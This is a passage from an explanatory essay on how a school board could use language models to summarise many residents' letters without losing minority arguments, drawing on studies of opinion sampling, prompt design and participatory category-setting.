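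The model would drop Ruth's argument even earlier, when it reduced her letter to "homework: negative". To preserve her argument, the list would need to record what each writer proposes and why. The board could then count the letters that share a proposal and reason, and give those counts to the writing model. This extension seems sensible, but results from film reviews with seven fixed aspects don't show whether it works.

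### Choosing which replies the model reads

A board could also give the model fewer letters and choose them carefully. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (Marozzo and Iannicelli, 2026) uses stratified sampling, which sorts opinions into classes by topic, emotion and whether they are positive or negative, then draws from each class in proportion to its size. The paper tests the method on product reviews, hotel reviews and political posts.

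The method's samples of 20 opinions preserved the topics of the full collection better than random samples of the same size. On a measure that combines how many topics a sample kept with how many it got right, the three versions of the method scored 0.65 to 0.68, compared with 0.57 for random sampling. The method also cut the text the model had to read by about 97.5 percent.

For small minorities, though, proportional allocation can be worse than random sampling. The simplest version multiplies each class's share of the opinions by 20 and rounds the result. A class with 3 percent gets one place (0.6 rounded up), but a class with 2 percent gets none (0.4 rounded down), so none of its opinions ever reach the model. A random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

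The board could fix this by reserving a place for every class, however small. It would also have to tell the model how many people each letter represents, or one letter in 20 would look like 5 percent of the town. Neither step helps if the classes are wrong. Ruth's letter would probably go into a large class of negative opinions about homework, and any letter from that class could be chosen instead of hers.

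Marozzo and Iannicelli also judged their summaries partly by how closely each resembled a summary of the full collection. They warn that the model may favour the majority when it reads the full collection. If it does, a summary of a sample can score well by reproducing that bias.

### Telling the model to keep the disagreement

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) studied how Wikipedia's language editions describe disputed events in Romanian history, including Vlad the Impaler's night attack on the Ottoman sultan's army in 1462. The researchers took conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles and asked a model to combine them, using four different prompts. Another model scored the results from 0 to 1.

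| Prompt | Neutrality | Conflict kept |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Keep the conflict and attribute each claim | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the plain request, the model often settled the dispute by adopting one side's version. This fits the idea that preference training turns a modest majority among raters into near certainty in the model's answers, although the experiment didn't test that cause. The prompt that required conflict did best, but two prompts that never mentioned conflict did almost as well, so most of the improvement may come from telling the model what kind of document to write. The evidence is thin because the experiment covered only one event and a model did the scoring.

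Creanga and colleagues warn that such prompts can create a false balance when one account is plainly wrong. Leaving out numbers can also mislead. If 700 residents object to stress and 30 object to marking, the summary "Some residents object to stress, while others object to marking" is true but makes the groups sound equal in size. The prompt should ask how many people hold each position.

Another problem is that Ruth's letter doesn't look like one side of a conflict. The Romanian and Turkish articles openly contradict each other, while Ruth and the people who complain about stress all seem to be against homework. A model that carefully preserves disagreements may still miss this one. The board would have to ask it to separate people who reach similar conclusions for different reasons, and none of the studies here tested that.

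### Who chooses the categories

Each of these remedies depends on categories that someone else has chosen, whether aspects of a film, classes of opinion or sides in a dispute. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that better categories are not enough if the people they describe have no say over them. He calls the problem "ontological flattening", which occurs when a system turns a contested idea into a fixed category, treats the category as neutral and gives people no real way to challenge it.

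His main example is a project to make image models draw more inclusive public spaces. Over two years, people from 30 community organizations came up with 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. The researchers then used majority votes to turn people's judgments into preferences that a model could learn. People preferred the resulting model to the original more often than not, but in many comparisons they answered "neutral". That answer could mean that someone saw a fair trade-off, couldn't tell from the picture or rejected the question. The training did not use those differences.

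Suppose the board's software sorts letters, including those from the Sabbath families, under "workload", "stress", "family time" and "other". Adding a category for religion would help, but the families might say that the commandment limits what the school may ask and doesn't belong in a list of preferences at all. Only they can point this out, and they need to see the list to do so.

Mushkani's paper is conceptual and relies on his own projects, so it doesn't show that giving people a say makes summaries more accurate. Every digest also has to simplify, which he accepts provided that the system has a limited purpose, documents its reasons, records dissent and lets people appeal.

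Without a model's digest, the letters may not get a careful human reading either. If the board has nobody to read 1,000 letters, Ruth's may go unread. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should help large groups deliberate, because traditional methods need trained staff and can rarely include more than a few hundred people. They grant that preserving minority perspectives is difficult.

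An appeal could take little time. The board could send each writer the sentence of the digest that is supposed to cover her letter and ask whether it does. Ruth can check her sentence in a minute, while a clerk would need weeks to check 1,000 letters. The families could reject "a healthier balance" and explain why.

The closest evidence comes from a UK experiment that Gudiño-Rosero describes. Groups of about five people wrote their opinions, criticized statements that a model had drafted and then chose a final one. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated them better at reflecting minority viewpoints. So a model doesn't always represent minority views worse than a person would, but the experiment doesn't show how much the criticism helped. A single dissenter also made up about 20 percent of each group, a much larger share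 than Ruth's group has.

Some writers won't answer the board's message, and others may approve a sentence because it sounds better than what they wrote. People with little time or weak English are probably the least likely to object, so the board itself would still need to compare some letters with the digest.
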